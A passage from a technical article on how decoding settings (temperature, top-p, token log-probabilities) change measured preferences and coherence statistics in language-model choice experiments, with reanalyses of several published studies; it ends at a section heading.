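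GPT-4o never chose "neither" in any of the 16,000 runs, so the two brands' utilities relative to that option have no finite estimate. The main results still list values of 32.0 for Pampers and 29.4 for Huggies, each with a standard error of 47. Sun and Zhang explain in an appendix that only the difference between the two values is identified, and this difference, 2.57, matches the fit without "neither".

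### Why token probabilities need fewer runs

Sun and Zhang needed 93 runs per price with sampled choices and 5 with token probabilities to come within 10% of the benchmark price coefficient 95% of the time. To come within 5%, they needed 383 runs with sampled choices and 16 with token probabilities. When they repeated the study with GPT-5.2, using token probabilities reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about six.

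The saving comes from removing the last random draw. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run ends in Pampers and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the probability of Pampers just before the token that settles the choice. Sun and Zhang's proof uses the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathbb{E}[b(1-b)]$$

The first term is the variance from the text before the choice, which differs from run to run. The second is the variance added by sampling the answer token. Recording $b$ instead of $Y$ removes the second term and, at $T = 1$ without truncation, keeps the average the same. In the diaper study, the variance averaged 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for token probabilities, a ratio of 24.

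If the answer is the first token, $b$ is the same in every run, apart from small variations in the software, so one query gives the exact split. Reading token probabilities saves fewer runs when the text before the answer largely determines the choice. In the earlier example, where two openings lead to A 95% and 30% of the time, the variance at $T = 1$ is 0.246 for choices and 0.101 for token probabilities, so reading the probabilities reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of only 2.4.

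Token probabilities also avoid infinite utilities in most cases. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" Bradley-Terry model, which replaces wins and losses with probabilities after correcting them for position bias. If the language model gives one option a 99.9% chance of winning, the other option receives a thousandth of a win. Every option then has at least a fraction of a win against every other, which satisfies Ford's condition without adding an invented result.

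### When log-probabilities are unavailable or misleading

Many providers return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or for none. Sun and Zhang requested 20 tokens per position, the most that OpenAI's interface allowed, and still recovered no probability for "neither". Answers that span several tokens take more computation to score. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* estimates that scoring 300 three-letter airport codes would take 300 to 900 passes through the model.

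Access can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. GPT-5.2 users can set temperature and top-p or request log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", according to OpenAI guidance quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as the default. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reports that log-probability requests fail on some other models in the GPT-5 series.

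Some researchers use small samples when they can't get log-probabilities. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) asks models to answer on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses the probabilities of the five digits for models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and takes ten samples at $T = 1$ from the others. An answer with a 5% probability doesn't appear in ten samples 60% of the time, so models measured by sampling can look more decisive than those measured by log-probabilities. When Zheng and colleagues sampled closed models, they left temperature and top-p at the providers' defaults.

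Researchers also need to know whether the returned values precede or follow temperature scaling. vLLM returns unscaled values by default, but *Differences from V0*, a copy of its guide, describes a setting that returns them after temperature and truncation. If the values already reflect $T = 0.5$, reading them as unscaled doubles the estimated log-odds. Multiplying unscaled values by 0.5 to undo scaling that never happened halves the estimate. Researchers can check by sending a one-token prompt at two temperatures, because only scaled values will change.

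Another reason for rejecting token probabilities, given in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, is that a chat model's training may leave them poorly calibrated. Calibration matters if the probabilities are supposed to match something outside the model, such as how often an answer is correct. But poor calibration doesn't distort a measurement of how often the model picks each option, because at $T = 1$ without truncation the software draws answers from exactly these probabilities.

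Long reasoning is a more serious problem. Suppose a model's reasoning favours A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, and the model then gives the favoured answer with 99.9% probability. The log-odds at the answer token are about 6.9 in most runs and −6.9 in the others, so a researcher can't recover the 80/20 split from a single reading. The researcher has to generate the reasoning many times, and reading probabilities instead of sampling answers barely reduces the number of runs needed because $b(1-b)$ is close to zero. Zheng and colleagues generated up to 8,192 tokens of new reasoning before each answer they sampled from Qwen3 32B.

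Sun and Zhang note that some providers hide the reasoning, and that a model may weigh several options before it commits to one, which makes the deciding token hard to locate. Asking for the decision first avoids this, but they warn that it may miss important turning points in the reasoning. Wasson and colleagues, who treat the first-token probability as the model's preference in their study of moral choices, acknowledge the same limit. In other studies, models that elaborate before answering have reached different conclusions.

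### Sampling at a higher temperature and rescaling

If researchers can't get log-probabilities but can adjust the temperature, they can sample at a high temperature and multiply the measured log-odds by $T$. The following calculation holds only for one-token answers to a fixed prompt, with one spelling per label and no truncation.

Let $p_T$ be the share of the preferred option at temperature $T$. With $K$ answers, the variance of the measured log-odds is approximately $1/[K p_T(1 - p_T)]$. Multiplying the log-odds by $T$ multiplies their variance by $T^2$, which gives

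$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{T^2}{K\,p_T(1-p_T)}$$

A higher temperature increases $T^2$ but also makes the split more even, which increases $p_T(1 - p_T)$. For a 99/1 preference, the variance is about $101/K$ at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$, the split becomes 91/9 and the variance falls to about $48/K$, so about half as many answers give the same precision. The table gives the variance multiplied by $K$ for several preferences.

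| Split at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 80/20 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 18 |
| 90/10 | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| 99/1 | 2,451 | 101 | 48 |

The variance is lowest when the split at the sampling temperature is about 92/8, or log-odds of 2.4. The best temperature is therefore the log-odds at $T = 1$ divided by 2.4, which gives 1.9 for a 99/1 preference. It is below 1 for preferences weaker than 92/8, so no single temperature is best for a whole set of comparisons. A study could begin at $T = 1$ and then sample the lopsided pairs at a higher temperature. All the answers can go into one fit, because a pair's log-odds are always the same utility gap divided by the known sampling temperature.

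The formula is a large-sample approximation and is of little use for ten answers. At $T = 1$, most samples of ten answers from a 99/1 preference are unanimous, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. For small samples, the main benefit of a higher temperature is that it makes unanimity less likely. The risk of unanimity also weakens the case for going below $T = 1$, because ten answers drawn from a 92/8 split all agree about 42% of the time.

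Invalid replies reduce the benefit of sampling at $T = 2$. In Foster's letter game, Gemma 4 gave a valid letter in 87% of replies at that temperature, which would preserve most of the benefit for a 99/1 preference. If fewer than about 48% of replies were valid, sampling at $T = 1$ would be more efficient for that preference.

*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) proves how many comparisons are sufficient to estimate the utilities of a full set of options to a given accuracy. The result applies when all utilities lie between $-b$ and $b$ and the estimates are restricted to the same range. For a Bradley-Terry model, the sufficient number is proportional to $(e^{2b} + 1)^2$.

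Halving the temperature doubles $b$. If $b$ is 1 at $T = 1$, so that the most lopsided possible split is 88/12, the number of comparisons that is sufficient rises 44-fold at $T = 0.5$. If the allowed error doubles along with the utilities, the increase is only 11-fold. These sufficient numbers are upper limits, and a typical study may need far fewer comparisons.

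## Which coherence statistics change with the decoding settings

Temperature divides the log-odds of every one-token choice by the same number, so it doesn't change which option wins each comparison or how the comparisons rank from most to least lopsided. Coherence statistics that use only the winners and this ranking stay the same at any temperature, but those that use the choice probabilities themselves change.

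Majority cycles and weak stochastic transitivity depend only on which option wins each comparison. In a majority cycle, $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if $x$ wins at least half the time against $y$, and $y$ against $z$, then $x$ wins at least half the time against $z$. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires $x$ to beat $z$ by at least the larger of the other two margins. Temperature preserves the order of the splits, so it doesn't change whether this stronger condition holds.

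The table assumes exact probabilities and two labels that share all the probability. Pooled splits don't always follow these rules.

| Statistic | Lower temperature | Top-p truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycles, weak stochastic transitivity | No change | No change |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | No change | Can hide a violation |
| Held-out accuracy with a threshold of one half | No change if the utility model fits exactly | Winners don't change, but the fit may |
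| Average confidence, decisiveness | Rises | Rises |
| Chance that sampled choices form a cycle | Falls to 0 or rises to 1 in the limit | Can rise or fall |
| Share of sets with every split at least 90/10 | Rises | Rises if $p$ is below 0.9 |
| Triangle inequality | Majority cycles eventually fail it | Can turn a pass into a failure |

If the splits between options fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, changing the temperature only rescales the utilities, so the predicted winners and held-out accuracy stay the same. Otherwise, the fitted ranking can shift slightly because temperature changes how much each comparison influences the fit.

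Truncation can hide a violation of strong stochastic transitivity by making different splits equal. If $x$ beats $y$ 90/10, $y$ beats $z$ 90/10 and $x$ beats $z$ only 85/15, the triad violates the rule. With a top-p of 0.8, all three splits become 100/0 and the violation disappears.

### Sampled cycles in two triads

Suppose a researcher asks about each pair in a triad once and checks whether the three answers form a cycle. In a transitive triad where $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $x$ beats $z$, each 60/40, a cycle can run in either of two directions. Its total probability is

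$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

In a cyclic triad, $z$ beats $x$ 60/40 instead, and the probability is $0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$. At $T = 1$ the two triads have almost the same probability, although only the first fits a ranking. The table shows how the probabilities diverge as the temperature falls.

| | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
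| Split in each pair | 55/45 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 84/16 | 100/0 |
| Sampled cycles, transitive triad | 25% | 24% | 21% | 14% | 0% |
| Sampled cycles, cyclic triad | 26% | 28% | 36% | 59% | 100% |

At very high temperatures both rates approach 25%, because coin flips produce a cycle in two of the eight possible sets of answers.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce how often sampled choices form a cycle in a transitive triad. Suppose that at $T = 1$, $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$ 90% of the time, but $x$ beats $z$ only 60% of the time. The cycle rate is then 29% at $T = 2$, 33% at $T = 1$ and 30% at $T = 0.5$. It reaches zero only when the model always chooses $x$ over $z$, the weakest of the three preferences.

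At $T = 1$, a top-p above 0.6 leaves both 60/40 triads unchanged. At $T = 0.25$, a top-p of 0.8 makes every pair unanimous, so the transitive triad never cycles and the cyclic one always does. Truncation can also make a transitive triad cycle more often when it changes only some of the pairs. With splits of 80/20, 80/20 and 65/35, the last between $x$ and $z$, the cycle rate is 25%. A top-p of 0.8 makes the first two pairs unanimous and leaves the third unchanged, which raises the rate to 35%.

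Counting the two directions of a cycle separately gives more information than the total. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could exploit a model with cyclic preferences by leading it round a loop of trades that it accepts, taking money from it each time. This exploit requires cycles that run mostly in one direction. If the splits fit a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any loop add up to zero, so both directions are equally likely at every temperature. In the cyclic triad, one direction is 3.4 times as likely as the other at $T = 1$ and 11 times as likely at $T = 0.5$.

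### The triangle inequality

Some researchers allow a model to have several rankings and to draw one at random for each choice. Such a mixture of rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality. With $P_{xy}$ as the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, it requires

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} + P_{zx} \le 2$$

for every triad. The limit is 2 because a single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "$x$ beats $y$", "$y$ beats $z$" and "$z$ beats $x$". An average over rankings can't exceed 2 either.

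The cyclic triad passes at $T = 1$, where the sum is 1.8, and fails at $T = 0.5$, where it is 2.08. It starts to fail as the temperature drops below about 0.58, where each split is two to one. A mixture of rankings can produce the 60/40 cycle because drawing $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$ equally often gives each option a two-to-one majority over the next, which is larger than 60/40.

Wasson and colleagues use the cyclic 60/40 triad to show that choices can satisfy the mixture model and violate weak stochastic transitivity. The reverse can also happen. If $x$ always beats $y$ and $y$ always beats $z$, but $x$ and $z$ split 50/50, the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the mixture model, because the sum is 2.5. Truncation can cause this violation. In the transitive triad with splits of 80/20, 80/20 and 65/35, a top-p of 0.8 raises the sum from 1.95 to 2.35.

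Heating has the opposite effect. As every split approaches 50/50, the sum approaches 1.5, so any triad passes at a high enough temperature.

Wasson and colleagues read exact first-token probabilities at $T = 1$, so their results can be recalculated for extreme temperatures. They tested their 60 sets of moral choices against the mixture model and the two single-ranking standards. The last two columns of the table are calculations that assume no exact ties.

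| Standard | Sets that meet it at T = 1 | Greedy decoding | Very high T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, at least 50% on every pair | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| One ranking, at least 90% on every pair | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| Mixture of rankings | 13 | 36 | 60 |

With greedy decoding, every split is 100/0, so a set either follows one ranking exactly or contains a cycle, and the three standards agree. At a very high temperature, every split is close to 50/50, which an equal mixture of all possible rankings would also produce. The finding that models often follow a ranking but seldom decisively is therefore specific to $T = 1$.

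The effect of presentation order is harder to attribute to temperature. Reversing the order of the two scenes changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The ranking and its violations depend only on which scene wins each comparison, and temperature can't change the winner.

Averaging moves probabilities towards 50/50, much as raising the temperature does. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models satisfied both the looser standard and the mixture model. None met the 90% standard, although GPT-5.2 had met it in 6 of its 12 separate sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash satisfied the mixture model after averaging but in none of its separate sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the ranking from the averaged probabilities matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

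### Tests built for deterministic choice

In the classical theory of revealed preference, choosing $x$ over $y$ shows that a person prefers $x$, and a later choice of $y$ over $x$ contradicts that preference. A language model with a stable 80/20 preference, asked the same question twice, gives different answers 32% of the time at $T = 1$, 11% at $T = 0.5$ and never with greedy decoding. A test that treats each reversal as an inconsistency therefore gives the same model different scores at different temperatures.

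Measures of spread also change with temperature. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) resamples answers to 175 questions and reports the effective number of equally held positions, $e^H$, where $H$ is the average entropy of the answers. A model that always gives the same answer to a question scores 1, and one that splits evenly between two answers scores 2. A model that splits 80/20 at $T = 1$ scores 1.65, but the same model scores 1.25 at $T = 0.5$. In this study, further training on a single subject (narrow fine-tuning) increased the spread, and mixing innocuous data into politically slanted economics training restored the original level. Comparing models at the same temperature is fair, but a wider spread may only mean that a model holds the same preferences less strongly.

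Taking the majority of several answers per pair removes the noise slowly. In the transitive 60/40 triad, with ties settled by coin flips, the majorities form a cycle 24% of the time with one answer per pair, 20% with ten, 15% with twenty and 2% with a hundred. Halving the temperature reduces the rate for twenty answers from 15% to 4%. Autenrieth counted cycles in randomly sampled triplets of teaching scenarios, with ten answers per pair. With this design, chance alone can produce cycles among weak preferences, and their number depends on the temperature.

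Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, point out that the transitivity axiom is an algebraic statement with no random variables, so it can't be compared directly with answers that vary. They instead tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, which allow for this variation.

Researchers gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 pairs of simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 or an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. They used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities, and ten random seeds, and presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 60,000 one-token choices. For each language model, gamble set and format, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well a statistical model that assumes transitive preferences and an unrestricted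 one predict the data. A factor below 0.316 counted as substantial evidence that transitivity was violated.

Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below that threshold, 10 for the mixture model and 1 for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, 7 of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and amounts with a dollar sign.

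These results rule out many strong cycles, but they are weak evidence of stable preferences. A language model that chose at random would produce splits near 50/50, which easily fit the mixture model. A language model that always answered "Gamble 1" would also produce such splits, because Song and colleagues pooled both orders of the gambles. The Bayes factor would even favour the mixture model on such data, because it is higher for a more restrictive model when the data fall within that model's limits, and only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options fit the mixture model. This could explain why results from the base versions, which had no chat training, consistently favoured the mixture model. The paper lists its random seeds but not its temperature or truncation settings, both of which can affect the mixture test.

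For numerical answers, the equivalent approach is to test averages. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of utilities can account for the average answer to every question, including judgments of single items and of the difference between two offers. Random variation around an average doesn't count as inconsistency, but the averages can depend on temperature. If a model at $T = 1$ answers 10 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2, and each number is a single token, its average answer is 28 at that temperature and about 15 at $T = 0.5$.

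### Larger models in "Utility Engineering"

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that preferences become more coherent as models grow. They report that larger models choose with higher average confidence, have fewer preference cycles and make choices that a utility model predicts more accurately. The increase in confidence, and possibly the decrease in cycles, could result from larger models having sharper distributions at $T = 1$, even if every model were equally consistent.

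For the second trend, the method of counting cycles matters. Mazeika and colleagues randomly sampled triads of outcomes, computed "the probability of a cycle", and plotted the log probability of cycles "in sampled preferences". For the method, they refer to an appendix on robustness checks, which doesn't describe it. They may have multiplied the choice frequencies in each triad, as in the two triads above, or counted the triads in which the majority choices form a cycle.

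If the frequencies were multiplied, sharper distributions alone could produce a large decline. The next table uses three outcomes with equally spaced Bradley-Terry utilities. Each row doubles the scale parameter κ without changing the ranking.

| Log-odds between neighbouring outcomes | Average share of the preferred outcome | Chance of a sampled cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 21% |
| 1 | 78% | 13% |
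| 2 | 91% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.06% |

Confidence increases and cycles disappear down the table, as in the published trends. The chance of a cycle declines more slowly when averaged over many outcomes, because some triads always contain three outcomes of similar value. If the utilities are normally distributed with a wide spread, each doubling of κ cuts this average to about a quarter.

Differences of this size are plausible. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, κ was about four times as large for Llama 3.1 70B as for Llama 3.1 8B, and about twice as large for Qwen 3 14B as for Qwen 3 8B. The task involves different choices from those in *Utility Engineering*, so these results show only that κ can grow considerably with model size.

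If Mazeika and colleagues identified cycles from the majority choice in each pair, exact probabilities would give the same cycles however sharply the answers split, as long as the majorities stayed the same. But they had twenty answers per pair, and sharper splits also make a sample of that size less likely to show the wrong majority.

The third trend is the best evidence against the scale-based explanation, because held-out accuracy depends only on which option wins each comparison. If accuracy still rises with model size, larger models seem to follow a single ranking more closely as well as choose more decisively.

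Small samples only partly weaken this reply. In a 60/40 comparison, twenty answers give the wrong winner 13% of the time and a tie 12% of the time. If coin flips settled the ties, even a perfect ranking would score only about 81% on such pairs, compared with 96% on the same pairs at $T = 0.5$. Researchers could estimate this ceiling for each model from its observed splits and check whether smaller models score further below their ceilings.

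In the paper, larger models also have utilities that are more similar to one another. This is harder to explain by the scale of the utilities, because similarity was measured with cosine similarity, which ignores uniform changes of scale. Noisier estimates for small models could still account for part of the increase. Sharper distributions probably contribute to the trends in confidence and cycles, but there is some evidence that the rankings also improve.

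*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) repeated two of these measurements on 20 models. In its Quora data, more capable models tended to have a lower probability of a cycle (a correlation of −0.67) and higher preference strength (0.51), measured as the average distance of the splits from 50/50. Both statistics can change with scale, so we cannot tell from these two trends whether they reflect greater coherence or only greater sharpness.

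The study also found that position bias affected its cycle counts. After it excluded models that picked one position about 76% of the time or more, the correlation between cycles and capability in the Quora data weakened to −0.60. In a second dataset, GDPval, the remaining correlation was −0.25 and no longer statistically significant.

### Decisiveness scores after fine-tuning

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measure what they call preference coherence with μ-decisiveness, the average of

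$$|2P(x \succ y) - 1|$$

over pairs of items, where $P$ comes from a fitted Thurstonian model. As a percentage, a 50/50 split scores 0, an 80/20 split 60 and a unanimous one 100. Temperature affects it directly. The 80/20 split scores 33 if the researcher samples at $T = 2$ and 88 at $T = 0.5$.

Training the finished Qwen3-14B chat model directly on invented documents, to give it new beliefs, reduced its score from 65.3 to 33.4. Grafting, which means training an earlier version of the model and adding the resulting change in weights to the chat model, reduced the score only to 44.5. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score fell from 84.8 to 41.6 with direct training and to 73.3 with grafting.

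The LessWrong forum post *your model organisms might be fried* uses the same score. It reports that μ-decisiveness generally rises with capability but falls sharply in most model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave in unusual or harmful ways.

A lower score can mean that a model has lost its ranking, that position bias has increased, or that the model has kept the same ranking with weaker preferences. If every pair had the same split, sampling the original Qwen3-14B at about $T = 2.2$ would reduce its score from 65.3 to 33.4 without changing any winner. A score of 33.4 corresponds to splits of about 67/33, which can still follow a perfectly consistent ranking, although Nutter and colleagues say that specific preferences stop being meaningful as they approach chance. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by reporting held-out accuracy and the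 correlation between the utilities before and after training.

### Six indices for portfolio choices

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports six indices based on axioms of rational choice, each with a maximum of 1. Three use only the sign of the log-odds, so they don't depend on temperature or κ. The other three depend on κ/T. The ranges in the table cover all twelve models at $T = 1$ without truncation.

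| Index | What it measures | Depends on κ/T? | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Does the model favour a portfolio with more return and less risk? | No | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Does the preference cross 50/50 as one portfolio gradually changes from worse to better than another? | No | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Do three separate comparisons fit one ranking? | No | 0.857 to 1.000 |
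| Completeness | How much probability is on valid labels? | Yes | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How evenly does the model split between identical portfolios? | Yes | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Do the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a worse third one is added? | Yes | 0.122 to 0.920 |

From these results, Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are stable but the intensity of their preferences changes. The indices themselves make this pattern more likely. The first three move only when a change in log-odds reverses the winner, while the last two fall as κ grows, even if the utilities behind the choices shift by the same amount.

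In an appendix, they report how often seven open-weight models gave the same letter in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and 42% of pairs that their utility function rated as equal. Position bias therefore affects choices between different portfolios as well as identical ones, mainly when the preference is weak. Changing the temperature would not alter these percentages, because they also depend only on signs.

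For the last index, let $D$ be the change in the log-odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu. Each menu scores

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

so no change gives 1. Gemma 4 scores 0.122 and Llama 3.1 (8B) scores 0.920, which makes Gemma 4 look far more sensitive to the irrelevant option. But κ is 1.482 for Gemma 4 and only 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Solving for the size of the shift gives

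$$|D| = \ln\left(\frac{2}{\mathcal{I}} - 1\right)$$

and dividing this by κ converts it into utility, measured in percentage points of expected return. The calculation for the seven open-weight models gives these results.

| Model | Index | Implied shift in log-odds | Shift divided by κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
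| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

Dividing by κ roughly reverses the models' stability ranking. Gemma 4 goes from the least stable model to the most stable, and Llama 3.1 (8B) goes from the most stable to the second least. Gemma 2 is the main exception, with a low index and the largest shift in utility. The reversal does not hold generally, because the two rankings are almost unrelated when the five proprietary models are included.

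The conversion is only approximate. The published index is an average over many menus. Because the formula is nonlinear, working backwards from that average underestimates the average shift, especially when shifts vary a lot between menus. The κ values also come from a different set of menus, and κ depends partly on the menus used. Adding a third option might change κ, in which case no single number would convert log-odds into utility.

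Buchanan and Foster noticed that models with low reflexivity tend to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives more, and they suggest that sensitivity to position causes both. Scale could also explain the pattern, because a large κ would lower both indices even if the two failures had separate causes. Neither explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite well, since it has an independence index of 0.802 despite a reflexivity of 0.000 and the second-largest κ.

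Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of scale. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have the same, nearly neutral attitude to risk, but with target κ values of 1, 2 and 4. The independence index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496, while monotonicity and transitivity stayed at 1.

If the shift in utility had been the same in all three copies, the index would have fallen only to about 0.90 and 0.80. By this calculation, the larger scale accounts for about a third of the decline, which implies that the copies also differ in how much the third option changes their relative utilities. Continuity, which scale alone can't affect, also fell, from 0.933 to 0.740 and 0.783, so training towards a larger κ did more than multiply the same preferences by a constant.

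## What published temperature comparisons found

Studies that repeat part of a preference experiment at another temperature often conclude that the setting hardly matters, even though halving the temperature doubles the log-odds in a one-token choice. This is possible because most of these studies compare rankings or average scores, which can stay the same while the split between options changes in every choice.

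Mazeika and colleagues compared fitted utilities at several temperatures. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared rankings of countries. Didenko and colleagues compared scores on cultural values. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) fitted a choice model to hotel bookings, which gives a coefficient that depends on preference strength.

| Study | Models | Settings compared | Result | Does the measure respond to a uniform change in strength? |
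|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Several temperatures | Utilities correlate above 0.99 | No |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | T = 0 to 0.8 against T = 1 | Mean rank correlations of 0.976 to 0.993 | Hardly |
| Didenko and colleagues | 11 models | T = 0 against vendors' recommended temperatures | Rank correlations of 0.966 and 0.989 | Partly |
| Kireyev | 7 models | T = 0 against T = 0.7 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 40 | Similar price coefficients, except one that nearly doubled | Yes |

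### Correlations between fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstonian means to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at different temperatures, then calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of settings. The correlations were above 0.99 for both models. They also varied the number of answers per prompt, which affected GPT-4o's means more.

Uniform changes of scale don't affect a Pearson correlation, so it can be close to 1 even when preference strength changes substantially. For example, if five outcomes have log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 against a neutral outcome at $T = 1$, their Thurstonian distances from it, with fixed, equal variances, are −2.10, −1.18, 0, 1.18 and 2.10. At $T = 0.5$, these become −3.40, −2.10, 0, 2.10 and 3.40. The nonzero distances grow by 60% to 80%, but the correlation between the two sets is 0.999.

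The comparison with sample size is therefore uneven. Random error lowers a correlation but doubling every preference does not, so a little sampling noise can look more important than the doubling. If sampling error makes up 5% of the variance in one set of utilities, that set's expected correlation with an error-free set is about 0.975, the square root of 0.95.

The result is good evidence that temperature did not rearrange the utilities of the 500 outcomes as a whole, but weaker evidence about exchange rates, which depend on a few outcomes at a time. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in five writing contexts, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The rankings from different contexts had a mean correlation of 0.96, but for the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times as large as in another. The experiment did not vary temperature, but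 it shows that individual ratios can change a lot even when the overall correlation is high.

Average confidence would be a better check because it rises as the splits move further from 50/50. Mazeika and colleagues use it to compare models of different sizes.

### Country rankings from T = 0 to T = 1

In the temperature test in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Llama 3.3 70B compared pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were objective, such as life expectancy. The model made these comparisons in five contexts and could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each answer. The researchers asked about each of the 105 pairs 20 times in both orders at every temperature except $T = 0$, where they asked once in both orders. The table compares each lower temperature with $T = 1$.

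| T | Significant changes in choices | Mean rank correlation | Mean change in a country's rank | Significant differences between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 30 | 0.976 | 0.54 | Not tested |
| 0.2 | 3 of 30 | 0.992 | 0.22 | 26 of 60 |
| 0.4 | 1 of 30 | 0.993 | 0.22 | 31 of 60 |
| 0.6 | 0 of 30 | 0.993 | 0.20 | 25 of 60 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 30 | 0.993 | 0.21 | 26 of 60 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 22 of 60 |

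Of 150 tests, 8 showed a significant change in choices, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. The rankings also showed no sign of drifting with temperature. Countries moved by an average of 0.21 places at $T = 0.8$ and 0.22 at $T = 0.2$, so most of this movement is probably ordinary variation between runs. Rewording the prompts moved countries further, by an average of 0.36 places.

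The larger change at $T = 0$ is harder to interpret. Greedy decoding produces one answer per prompt, with a single line of reasoning, so one unusual argument can determine the result of a comparison that would otherwise be averaged over 20 answers. Some of the change could therefore come from having fewer answers.

None of this shows whether the splits became sharper. Trhlik and colleagues tested for changes in choices with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which adds up the changes within each pair of countries. Suppose the first country in one pair wins 80/20 and the first country in another loses 20/80. In a one-token choice, halving the temperature changes these splits to 94/6 and 6/94. The first country's share rises by 14 points in one pair and falls by 14 in the other, so the sum is zero. Real pairs wouldn't cancel exactly, but the test can still miss sharpening because it detects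 consistent shifts in one direction, while cooling strengthens whichever country is already ahead.

The study also used a Mann–Whitney test to compare each country's ranks across the 20 repeats at two temperatures, and found significant changes for at most 2 of 90 combinations of country and trait. This test mainly detects whether a country has moved up or down, so it could easily miss a case where lowering the temperature only made the country's rank vary less between repeats.

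The same votes could provide a direct test of preference strength. Trhlik and colleagues discard a decision from the main test unless the model picks the same country in both orders. For one-token answers, let $a$ and $b$ be the log-odds of picking a given country in the two orders at $T = 1$. If the two answers are independent, the odds of picking that country twice rather than the other country twice are

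$$\frac{\sigma(a/T)\,\sigma(b/T)}{\sigma(-a/T)\,\sigma(-b/T)} = e^{(a+b)/T}$$

where σ is again the logistic function. A constant position bias cancels, as it does when log-odds are averaged. The log-odds among consistent decisions are therefore exactly proportional to $1/T$, which is not true of ordinary pooled shares. In the earlier kayak example, with log-odds of 3 and −1, they are 2 at $T = 1$ and 4 at $T = 0.5$. With reasoning before the answer, the relation might no longer hold, and comparing these log-odds across temperatures would show by how much.

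The last column of the table might show a slight effect of sharpening. Suppose a pair splits 50/50 in one context and 60/40 in another at $T = 1$. Halving the temperature widens the difference between the contexts from 10 points to 19, which is easier to detect. But the number of significant differences doesn't rise steadily as the temperature falls, and the experiment with reworded prompts also found 31 significant differences out of 60 without changing the temperature, so the 22 at $T = 1$ may just be low by chance.

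Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context affects preferences far more than temperature does. Their evidence supports this for rankings. Their comparison of effects on preference strength is biased toward context, because their tests detect the kind of change that context causes but mostly miss the kind that temperature should cause.

### Average scores on cultural values

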